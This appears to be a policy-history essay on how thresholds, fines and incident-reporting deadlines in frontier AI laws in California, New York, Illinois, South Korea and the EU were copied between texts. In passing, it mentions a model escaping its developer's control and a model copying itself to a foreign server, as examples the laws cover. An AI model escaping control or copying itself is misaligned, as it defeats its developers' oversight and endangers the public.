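The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) is open about this. The committee wrote that the bill "draws inspiration from" SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the working group's report. It noted that the threshold was ten times the EU's and matched one of those in SB 1047. Since the same senator wrote both bills, this counts as stated copying. The committee's discussion of scope reports the gap between California and Europe without arguing for either side of it. (It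 also describes large developers as those with access to 10^26 operations *per second*, although the committee's own summary of the bill, a few pages earlier, has the total right.)

In 2024 Wiener justified 10^26 as a level that no existing model had reached. In the 2025 analysis he said SB 53 applied only to companies that have trained a model with 10^26 operations, and that these companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their most advanced models. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes a letter in which the bill's sponsors also argued that the threshold would cover only the largest developers and would not burden smaller ones.

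Growth in training compute explains the change. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found growth of four to five times a year for the leading models. Seventeen months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the July 2025 version of SB 53, and over that time growth at those rates comes to

4^(17/12) ≈ 7 to 5^(17/12) ≈ 10

If the largest models at the start used about 10^25 operations, the largest at the end would have used between 7 × 10^25 and 10^26, roughly reaching a threshold that had been well above them.

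The best evidence that California inherited 10^26, rather than working it out afresh, is that fresh reasoning in 2025 could easily have led to a different number. The 2024 approach of choosing a power of ten comfortably above every existing model would have given 10^27. If the aim was to cover the leading companies with room to spare, legislators might have chosen 10^25. The inherited number did suit the law's new purpose, because a transparency law is more useful if it applies to companies that exist, but this was either luck or the result of Wiener fitting the purpose to the number.

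Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), counts the original training run and later fine-tuning toward one total, with no separate figure for fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. A company that uses a little computing power to fine-tune somebody else's model therefore does not become a frontier developer, which avoids the problem that troubled the committee in 2024.

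### New York copies twice

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. As Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes it, a frontier model was mainly one that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. (Hunton prints the number as "10°26", the same kind of slip as the tilde in the EU's November 2023 draft.)

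SB 53 can't be the source of New York's combination of 10^26 and a cost condition, because it had no compute threshold until July. The executive order could be the source of the 10^26, but it had no cost condition. California's SB 1047 had both, with the same values, also joined by "and". New York's drafters therefore most likely took the pair from that bill, which Newsom had vetoed the year before. This is an inference, and the wording supports it only modestly, since New York wrote "computational operations" and mentioned integer and floating-point operations as examples.

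The second round of copying is far easier to see. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and most of the changes brought it into line with SB 53 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amending bill, which reached the Senate in January, repealed and replaced the whole article on frontier models instead of adjusting the definitions one by one (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

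The new text opens with legislative findings that show it came from California. California's legislature had found that incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge. The version published by the New York State Senate has only "monitor effectively". Both legislatures then declare their intent to create more transparency and observe that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The two sentences are identical except that New York replaced the "but" between the halves with "and", losing California's concession that transparency would not be enough.

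California's findings became law more than three months before New York's bill existed, so any copying between them must have gone from California to New York. The copying is inferred, but there is hardly any doubt about it. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

MultiState reports that New York's final act follows California's law in which models it covers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that New York still requires more than $100 million in compute costs. That condition is from the June 2025 version, so the comparison with Illinois seems to use a text that New York had already replaced.

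### Illinois makes three

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi and colleagues say it generally follows the Californian and New York laws, with one large addition, a yearly audit by an independent third party. The act has the 10^26 threshold and California's revenue test, but its main deadline for reporting incidents matches New York's rather than California's. This combination suggests that the drafters copied from both laws.

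These are the definitions in order of date, with the executive order for comparison:

| Text | Computation | Other conditions for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | None, but a lower figure of 10^23 for biological models |
| SB 1047, California (June 2024 version, vetoed) | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Computing cost above $100 million |
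| RAISE Act, New York (June 2025 version) | More than 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" | Computing cost above $100 million |
| SB 53, California (September 2025) | "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Must be a "foundation model"; later fine-tuning counts toward the total |
| RAISE Act, New York (amended March 2026) | Follows California | Must be a "foundation model" |
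| SB 315, Illinois (July 2026) | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Must be a foundation model |

The cost condition first appears in the second row and disappears in the fourth. The 10^26 threshold and the mention of integer operations stay the same throughout.

Governor Newsom presented California's law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* says that New York has already replicated the law and that similar bills are under way in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the state bills as signs of an emerging consensus on how to regulate frontier models, focused on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. That may be right about the frameworks, but "consensus" would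 be too strong a word for the 10^26 threshold, because it suggests that several legislatures considered where to set it and came to the same answer.

### The figure may return to federal law

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Wiener had worried about the order's future in his press release, and he was right. When Newsom signed SB 53 eight months later, California enacted a threshold from a federal rule that no longer existed. By then, the number that the White House had introduced was kept in use mainly by the states.

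The federal government then tried to discourage state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose laws conflicted with national policy. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), the pressure led states including Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back legislation, but did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

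Members of Congress have since proposed adopting the state model instead. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the draft would essentially make the three states' regime federal, along with other measures. If Congress passed such a law and kept the states' definition of a frontier model, 10^26 would return to federal law, this time from the states' laws.

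SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model by January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and must align with a federal definition so far as that is consistent with the act's purposes. If Congress copied 10^26 from the states, California officials would find at the next review that the federal threshold matched theirs, and could reasonably take this as a sign that theirs is sound. But Congress would have taken the number from California, which took it from the White House, so the match would provide no new information about whether the number is right.

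The rule still has a practical justification. A developer facing one federal definition and three slightly different state ones has to work out its status four times. Using the same definition saves that effort, whether or not the number is good.

### South Korea chooses between two figures

South Korea is the clearest case outside the United States of a government openly copying the 10^26 threshold. Its AI Basic Act left the compute threshold to a government decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced the draft decree on 12 November 2025 and gave the public 40 days to comment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The ministry's release explained the 10^26 threshold by referring to the American standard, and listed the EU's 10^25 alongside California's 10^26.

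California's SB 53 is the best candidate for the American standard the officials meant. The release names California, and SB 53 was the only one of the three measures on course to apply when South Korea's own act came into force in January 2026. The executive order had been revoked almost ten months earlier, and Hochul had not yet signed New York's RAISE Act, though the legislature had passed it. But Newsom had signed SB 53 only 44 days before the release, and ministries don't usually draft a decree in six weeks. Officials may have settled on 10^26 while working from the order or from SB 1047, then cited California because its law was the example still in place by November.

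The Korean case is more informative than the others because South Korea had modelled much of its act on the EU's, which would have suggested a threshold of 10^25. The ministry included that figure in its own document but chose 10^26, which covers fewer companies. This choice fits its stated aims for the decree. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry wanted to reduce the risks for companies and make the rules more predictable, and it promised at least a year of guidance before imposing any fines. None of this shows that 10^26 is a better measure of danger than 10^25, since a ministry mainly concerned with leniency could have chosen the higher figure without any view on that question.

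The decree also adds its own criteria besides computation. Unlike New York, South Korea therefore copied the American number without copying a whole American definition.

### Why 10^26 and not 10^25?

Neither the three states nor South Korea adopted the EU's threshold of 10^25, although EU negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. In its April 2024 analysis, California's Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the EU AI Act's definition of artificial intelligence, along with definitions from the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and three American sources, and drew on international wording for the definition it proposed. But it cited only Biden's order for the compute threshold.

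The 10^26 threshold probably spread partly because it was easier to pass. At every stage, sponsors defended it by pointing to how few companies it would affect. In early 2024, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered models already on the market and imposed duties on their developers from the first day. A threshold of 10^26 would have affected no one yet, so it was hard for any company to argue that the bill would hurt a product it was selling, although the bill still faced opposition.

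The legal setting also gives cautious state legislators a reason to set the threshold high. An error in the EU's number is less serious because officials can correct it case by case, while the state laws set a firm line and allow no such discretion. I would not put much weight on this, however, since SB 1047 originally included a benchmark test that could have caught smaller models, and it still used 10^26.

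Once California had a law in force, uniformity itself became a reason for other states to use 10^26. The amendments Hochul obtained kept New York's threshold at 10^26 and removed differences between the rest of the bill and California's law. A fourth state that preferred 10^25 would now have to explain why developers should face duties there that they do not face in California, New York or Illinois. It would also need evidence for the lower figure, although nobody had produced such evidence for 10^26.

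Whether 10^26 has more followers than 10^25 also depends on what one counts. The EU AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, so 10^25 governs more countries than 10^26 does, though none of their parliaments had to copy it. The American adoptions were not independent. SB 1047 took its figure from the order, SB 53 took it from SB 1047, New York took it first from one Californian text and then from another, and Illinois took it from the laws of both states. Along that route, only the official at the White House briefing and Wiener in 2024 are on record giving a reason to prefer 10^26 to the level of existing models, and both reasons depended on the models of the time.

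## Which figures for money, harm and usage were copied?

The 10^26 threshold passed from California to New York and Illinois unchanged. Most of the dollar amounts and casualty numbers in the same laws changed on the way, some twice in one summer. California's committee papers record the changes and occasionally give a reason.

### From training costs to revenue

The first figure was SB 1047's $100 million threshold for the computing cost of training a model. It was probably the compute threshold converted into dollars, since the July 2023 white paper had estimated the cost of a 10^26 training run at nearly $100 million or more. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a newsletter post about the amended bill, Zvi thought the dollar threshold made it very clear that the bill affected only a handful of big companies. The drawback was some extra complexity, because a developer near the threshold would need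 to know the market price of computing power to tell whether it had crossed it.

New York's legislature put the same cost test in its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. California then switched from cost to the developer's revenue. The source of its first revenue figure is on record.

On 7 July 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a transparency law for the largest AI developers. The proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), suggested exempting smaller companies. As examples of cutoffs it had discussed internally, the company gave annual revenue "on the order of $100 million", or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. Both figures were tentative, and Anthropic asked startups what the thresholds should be.

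Nine days later, SB 53 had a revenue floor of $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection announced the amendment in its analysis of 16 July, calling the figure "a threshold recently referenced by Anthropic" and saying it would protect smaller startups. The figure was thus openly copied from a company that the law would regulate, and what had been a rough example became an exact legal limit.

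The committee copied the revenue test Anthropic had suggested but left out the spending test. Suppose a startup raises $3 billion, spends $1.5 billion of it on research in a year and has no revenue yet. Anthropic's spending test would cover it, and so would SB 1047's cost test if one of its models cost enough to train. A test based only on revenue would exempt it. The same amendments deleted a proposed finding that 10^26 operations already captured "only highly resourced developers", which would have fit poorly with a new clause to protect small developers.

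In September legislators raised the floor to $500 million. The committee's analysis that month lists this among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't explain why legislators chose that figure rather than, say, $250 million.

The September version raised the revenue floor fivefold, but it also imposed duties on some developers below the floor, who had none under the July amendments. Any developer above the compute threshold now had to report serious incidents and publish basic information about its models, and only those also above the revenue floor had the heavier duties. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue therefore had lighter duties than under the July amendments, while one with $50 million went from having no duties to having some. The September version also counted the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company could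 not avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

According to the San Francisco Public Press, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI met both the compute and the revenue thresholds when Governor Newsom signed the law.

When New York amended the RAISE Act, it adopted the $500 million floor and dropped the $100 million cost test. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, though the sponsors wanted stronger rules. Illinois also used $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

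In June 2026 Anthropic (2026), whose earlier example had started the process, published a new framework for governments with a revenue threshold of $500 million. It didn't explain why it had raised the threshold from $100 million. Unlike the state laws, the framework counts only revenue from AI and adjusts the threshold for inflation. It also restores the alternative that California left out, research spending above $1 billion a year. Its compute threshold is the EU's 10^25 rather than the states' 10^26, so the company wasn't simply endorsing the state laws. But it most likely took the $500 million from them, so its use of that figure isn't independent support for the laws.

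### Fifty people or a billion dollars

All three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet the casualty threshold, although California's legislative analyses tend to shorten it to "50 deaths".

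The number of people was originally 100, both in the 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 and in the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June. Those dates don't show which state used the figure first, because both bills had earlier drafts.

At a hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener about the choice. "I don't know where you'd get a hundred?" she said, adding that it seemed like a lot, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later told the Public Press, "We had to pick a number," and said officials had to make companies understand the consequences of large-scale safety events.

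The committee's July analysis gives a reason for having a high threshold, which is to capture "only the most dire situations". That would support 50, 100 or 500 equally well, and the committee wrote it about 100 in the same document that cut the number to 50. The analysis explains the new revenue floor and the new penalties but not this change. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee, so her objection is the likeliest cause. (The San Francisco Public Press dates the cut to 5 September, but the marked-up bill in the July analysis already has it.)

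The committee left the damage figure at $1 billion. If the two tests are meant to describe equally serious events, $1 billion corresponded to 100 people before the change and 50 people after it:

$1 billion ÷ 100 = $10 million per person

$1 billion ÷ 50 = $20 million per person

Each figure was probably a round number that sounded catastrophic. If a committee had calculated one from the other, it would have changed both.

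The $1 billion figure stayed the same, but less of the damage counted toward it. In early July the bill covered damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September it covered only damage from a single incident and excluded falls in the value of a company's shares. A series of AI-assisted thefts that together cost $1 billion might have met the July test, but would not meet the September one unless a single theft was that large.

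The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, replaced the state's 100-person test with California's 50-person test. It also has California's exclusion for share prices, in nearly identical words and as a separate section, which is better evidence of copying than the $1 billion figure. Levi and colleagues still give New York's figure as 100 in their comparison with Illinois, but the amended text reads "more than fifty people".

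The exact number of people probably matters less than it seems. A developer assessing whether its model could help someone release a pathogen can't estimate casualties precisely enough to distinguish 60 from 90. Whether the threshold is 50 or 100 would matter more after a disaster, when the developer has to decide whether the event legally counts as a catastrophe. This may be why the industry accepted a lower number while fighting over other parts of the bill.

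### Fines and a ratio of one to three

SB 1047 would have tied fines to the cost of the model. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it for a first offence and 30% for a repeat. New York's June 2025 bill had fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. For the cheapest model that SB 1047 could cover, its percentages give the same amounts:

10% × $100 million = $10 million

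30% × $100 million = $30 million

New York's drafters probably took the fines from SB 1047, since they had probably taken the compute threshold and the cost test from it too. The copying is inferred, but it would explain both amounts and the ratio between them. If so, the drafters replaced percentages of training cost with fixed sums, so the maximum fine no longer rose with the cost of the model. For a first offence involving a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $10 million under New York's bill.

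In early July 2025, California's SB 53 had blank spaces where the amounts of the fines should have been. The committee's amendments filled them in with a scale that depended on what the developer knew and how dangerous the violation was:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, with 30 days to correct a first one
- up to $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both
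- up to $1 million for a first violation that was both, and up to $10 million for any later one

In September, legislators replaced this scale with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with penalties adjusted for severity. The committee listed the cut from $10 million to $1 million among the concessions to the bill's opponents. But the $10 million maximum had applied only to repeated violations that were knowing and dangerous, and the maximum for a first such violation was already $1 million. For minor violations, the maximum rose a hundredfold, from $10,000 to $1 million, although a court would presumably impose less for a late document.

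When New York amended its law, it reduced its maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is also $1 million, but it doesn't rise for repeat violations. New York seems to have copied California's amount and kept its own one-to-three ratio, which comes from SB 1047's 10% and 30%. Illinois has the same two maximums as New York, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that they also apply to a developer that fails to obtain the independent audit Illinois requires.

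A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, with revenue of $500 million, and a $3 million fine is 0.6%. The shares are far smaller for the largest companies. California's fine punishes violations such as a missing document, a false statement or a failure to follow the developer's own safety framework, not the deaths themselves. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated the connection when it divided the state's maximum fine by the 50 people in the definition of catastrophe to get $20,000 per life.

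Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the same newspaper that even a low fine sends companies a message, and that without one they would have no reason to comply. Her argument supports having a fine but not any particular amount. Anthropic's 2026 framework recommends penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue, but none of the three state laws includes such penalties.

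### South Korea copies from itself

Some of South Korea's triggers for making foreign AI companies appoint a local representative probably came from another South Korean law. The Ministry of Science and ICT listed four triggers in its draft decree of November 2025:

- total sales of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- sales of AI services of at least 10 billion won
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea
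- an official request for data after an incident involving its AI services

*A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act* (Jeon, 2025) compares an earlier draft with the country's Personal Information Protection Act. The thresholds of 1 trillion won (about $750 million) and a million daily users, averaged over three months, resemble that act's criteria for appointing a representative. The two figures appear together and serve the same purpose in both laws, so coincidence is unlikely.

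The ministry did not explain these amounts in its release, but it said that officials tried to minimise duplicate regulation, which would be a sensible reason to reuse them. A foreign company that already has a privacy representative can see at once that it will also need one for AI.

The reused numbers still measure what mattered for privacy. A million daily users is a good indication of how many people a data leak could affect. It is less useful for judging how dangerous an AI system is, since one malicious user could do serious harm even with a system that few people use. The number of users is still a reasonable way to decide which companies need a local contact.

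Jeon describes the 10 billion won trigger (about $7.5 million) as an addition specific to the AI law. This suggests that officials kept the general criteria and added a much lower threshold for companies that specialise in AI. However, Jeon compared the AI law only with the privacy act. The 10 billion won may have come from the country's network law, which Asia Business Daily had named as another model.

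### Which figures moved in the bargaining

The table lists where each figure first appears in these documents. Some may have an earlier source.

| Figure | First use | Later uses | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million training cost | SB 1047, June 2024 | RAISE Act, June 2025; removed by the 2026 amendments | Limits the law to a few large developers |
| $100 million annual revenue | Anthropic, July 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 amendments; replaced in September | Protects startups; the amount was only an example |
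| $500 million annual revenue | SB 53, September 2025 | Amended RAISE Act; Illinois; Anthropic's 2026 framework | "To address opposition concerns" |
| More than 100 people | RAISE Act, June 2025, or an earlier draft of either bill | SB 53, early July 2025; both states later changed it to 50 | "We had to pick a number" |
| More than 50 people | SB 53, July 2025 amendments | Amended RAISE Act; Illinois | None known |
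| $1 billion in damage | SB 53, by early July 2025 | Amended RAISE Act; Illinois | Limits the law to the most serious events |
| Fines of $10 million, then $30 million | RAISE Act, June 2025, probably from SB 1047's percentages | Replaced by the 2026 amendments | None known |
| Fine of $1 million | SB 53, September 2025, as the maximum for any violation | First violations in New York and Illinois | "To address opposition concerns" |
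| Fine of $3 million for later violations | Amended RAISE Act | Illinois | None known |
| 1 trillion won in sales; 1 million daily users | Probably South Korea's privacy act | AI Basic Act decree | None known |
| 10 billion won in AI sales | AI Basic Act decree, or possibly the network law | None known | None known |

In California, the figures that changed in the industry's favour determined which companies had the heavier duties and how much a violation could cost them. Companies have a reason to fight over these figures because they directly affect costs. The figures are also easy to negotiate, since replacing $100 million with $500 million takes one edit and both sides can see exactly how much one has conceded. The change to the casualty figure made the law stricter instead, apparently because a legislator thought 100 was too many.

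It is harder to tell who obtained which changes. Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press that the September changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, an industry association. When the newspaper asked who was behind individual edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer. The committee's phrase about opposition concerns shows that the numbers were concessions, but not who asked for $500 million or what they gave in return.

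New York and Illinois then copied amounts from California's negotiated deal, but not all of its other terms. California's July amendments had required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement in the same round of concessions that raised the revenue floor to $500 million. Illinois kept the $500 million floor but required audits, starting in 2028. Any trade-off California's negotiators had made between audits and the revenue floor therefore didn't carry over to Illinois, which needed its own justification for the floor.

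## Where do the deadlines for reporting AI incidents come from, and are they justified?

California, New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold and revenue floor, but California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, a fifth of that time. Both deadlines were used in other fields before any AI law existed. Makers of drugs and medical devices have long had 15 days to report many kinds of serious harm, and companies often have 72 hours to report a data breach or cyberattack.

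### Fifteen days and medical devices

Article 73 of the EU AI Act makes companies that sell high-risk AI systems report serious incidents to national authorities. The text in the European Commission's *Article 73* gives them 15 days in general, 10 if somebody has died and two in a few especially grave cases. Manufacturers of medical devices have the same three deadlines under Article 87 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. The rest of the two articles matches closely too:

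| Subject | Medical devices, Article 87 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The period must "take account of the severity of the serious incident" | The same words |
| General deadline | Immediately after finding a causal link, or that one is reasonably possible; at most 15 days after becoming aware | Immediately after finding a causal link, or that one is reasonably likely; at most 15 days after becoming aware |
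| Death | 10 days, which also applies to an unanticipated serious decline in health | 10 days, for deaths only |
| Gravest cases | 2 days, for a serious public health threat | 2 days, for a "widespread infringement" or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Incomplete first report | Allowed, with a complete one to follow | Allowed, in almost the same words |
| Doubt about whether to report | The manufacturer must report anyway | No such rule |
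| Many similar incidents | Authorities can agree to periodic summaries | No such rule |

Article 73 and the device regulation share three deadlines, arranged the same way, and whole phrases, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Article 73 doesn't acknowledge any copying, so this is an inference. However, a later paragraph of the article cites the device regulation by number, which shows that the drafters knew of it.

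Another rule in Article 73 looks like it was carried over from rules for physical products. A company investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the AI system in a way that might hide the cause. Older European Commission guidance on medical devices has a similar rule, and explains that some devices degrade after contact with blood and that cleaning one can destroy evidence. Software is easier to preserve, because a company can copy it before changing it. The rule still has some use for AI, since a developer in a hurry to fix a system might overwrite the version that caused the harm.

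The AI Act's drafters also left out the rule that a medical device manufacturer must report an incident within the normal deadline even if it isn't sure the incident is reportable, although it is often harder to say why an AI system did something than why a pump failed. The Act's 10-day deadline is also narrower. If a medical device unexpectedly causes a serious injury, the manufacturer has 10 days to report it, while the provider of an AI system used in hiring or policing has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health.

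The two-day deadline changed the most. In device law it covers threats to public health, which makes sense, because a danger that is still spreading is more urgent than a death that has already happened. Disruption of critical infrastructure fits the same reasoning. A widespread infringement may not. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) quotes the act's definition, which covers breaches of EU law that harm, or are likely to harm, the collective interests of individuals. So a company could have two days to report unlawful credit scoring in several countries and ten days to report that its system had killed someone. (The Commission was late with this guidance. The act required it by 2 August 2025, and the draft came out in late September.)

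### Where the device deadlines came from

The same older device guidance gave manufacturers two days to report a serious public health threat, 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health, and 30 for everything else. The European Commission (2012) proposed a new regulation that replaced all three deadlines with a single limit of 15 days. The final regulation of 2017 set deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. The negotiators seem to have kept the Commission's 15 days for other incidents and restored the two shorter deadlines.

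The AI Act went through nearly the same steps. The Commission's 2021 proposal set a single limit of 15 days. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 would have cut it to 72 hours. The final act kept the 15 days and added the device regulation's two shorter deadlines. This may have been a compromise with the Parliament, since it sped up reporting of the worst incidents without changing the general limit, but that is a guess.

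Drug safety rules already used a 15-day deadline. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States drew up a guideline in 1994 that gives the sponsor of a clinical trial 15 calendar days to report a serious and unexpected reaction, or seven if it is fatal or life-threatening. American rules on marketed drugs require "15-day Alert reports". Other countries use 15 days for medical devices too. A comparison by BSI, a standards and certification company, lists a 2004 Japanese ordinance that allows 15 calendar days, even for a death.

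The Commission may have borrowed the 15-day device deadline from drug safety, but its 2012 proposal sets the same deadline for other reports. A company has 15 days to tell authorities that it has halted a clinical study on safety grounds, or that a study has ended. These events have little in common with each other or with a device failure such as an exploding battery, so 15 days seems to have been the drafters' usual idea of a short but reasonable time.

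None of these articles explains why the limit is 15 days rather than 10 or 20. They only state the principle that worse incidents need faster reports, which can justify having several deadlines but doesn't say how long any of them should be. The device guidance does show why a manufacturer might need a couple of weeks. It often has to get the device back from a hospital before it can learn anything. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can start reading the logs the same day. (A developer that has released its model for anyone to download may have no logs at all, and is in a worse position than the pump manufacturer.)

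### Seventy-two hours and data breaches

The best-known 72-hour rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A company must notify the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach. The European Commission's 2012 proposal set the deadline at 24 hours where feasible, and negotiators later extended it to 72.

Something similar happened in the United States, where a 2021 Senate bill would have required companies to report major cyberattacks within 24 hours. Industry objected that this was too short, and the law Congress passed in 2022 gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours, but keeps 24 hours for ransom payments. In both cases, 72 hours seems to have been a compromise, and it wasn't a measurement of how long an investigation takes.

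The GDPR's limit is also less strict than it looks. A company can notify late if it gives reasons for the delay, and it can supply the details in stages. The EU has since proposed extending the limit.

California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, introduced the 72-hour deadline to AI legislation. It would have required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The 2022 federal law also starts its 72 hours when a company reasonably believes that an attack has happened. SB 1047 counted the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a kind of safety incident, so a deadline from computer security was a natural choice. That the bill copied the federal deadline is an inference from the shared number and similar trigger.

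The path from SB 1047 to the later state laws is clearer. New York's June 2025 bill repeated SB 1047's wording about facts and reasonable belief. Illinois's law also uses it, starting the reporting period when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). This shared wording is stronger evidence of copying than the 72-hour deadline, which appears in many laws, because few drafters would arrive at the same phrase independently.

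Both sets of deadlines can also apply under the EU AI Act. Some companies already have to report incidents under sector rules that the act treats as equivalent. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance gives the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive as an example. These companies would use Article 73 of the AI Act only to report violations of fundamental rights, and would report everything else under their sector's rules. The directive requires a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. An AI failure at a power company could therefore fall under the directive's deadlines, even though the AI Act has its own two-day deadline for infrastructure.

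### Why California chose 15 days

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, gave developers 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasted this deadline with New York's in its July 2025 analysis, but didn't explain in its discussion of incident reporting why the bill allowed 15 days.

A likely reason is that the purpose of reporting had changed. Newsom's working group had recommended "adverse event reporting", a medical term, and the committee quoted the group's comparison with government systems that collect reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. These systems exist mainly to help regulators and companies learn from many incidents over time. In SB 53's findings, the legislature likewise described incident reporting as a way for the state to monitor the effects of AI after its release.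 If the aim is to learn, a more complete report within two weeks may be more useful than a sparse one within three days.

The bill also drew on the EU AI Act, whose general deadline is 15 days, but that alone is weak evidence that the number came from there. A third possibility is that a longer deadline was easier to pass. Wiener told the broadcaster KQED that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom on a bill Newsom would sign, but he didn't mention the deadline.

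The committee questioned the 15-day deadline after comparing it with New York's 72 hours. It asked whether an effective response needed faster reports, and whether the attorney general, who was then going to receive them, was the right person to deal with an imminent threat. Wiener agreed to an amendment under which a developer would first alert law enforcement in an emergency, but would still have 15 days to send the state its report. The committee's example of an emergency was a developer finding that its model had helped someone make a biological weapon.

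The 24-hour rule for imminent danger began as California's response to New York. It applies when a developer discovers that an incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", according to the enacted text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The committee explained why urgent reporting was needed but not why the deadline should be 24 hours. Its analysis uses "immediately" in one place and 24 hours in another, which suggests that the number was mostly a way to make "immediately" enforceable.

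California's law requires the developer to tell whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, rather than naming one emergency contact. This is sensible for a bomb threat, but less so for a model that has copied itself to a server in another country. In that case, it could take a company several of its 24 hours to work out whom to call.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline even when it replaced much of the rest of its law with California's text. The deadline had a precedent in the state, where the Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours since 2017. The amended RAISE Act gives the same department the job of overseeing AI developers. Illinois then adopted both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 24-hour rule. The extra burden was small by then, because large developers already had to prepare for New York's deadline.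 OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Crowell & Moring, so at least one affected company seems to have found 72 hours acceptable.

### The EU's code of practice and South Korea

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55, which requires them to report incidents "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission's draft guidance does not address this duty.

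The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, fills the gap. It uses the limits in Article 73 of 2 days for incidents affecting infrastructure, 10 days for deaths and 15 days for other serious harm. It adds a limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including those in which a model's weights get out. These limits apply to the first report. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The medical-device numbers have thus reached the companies that train the largest models.

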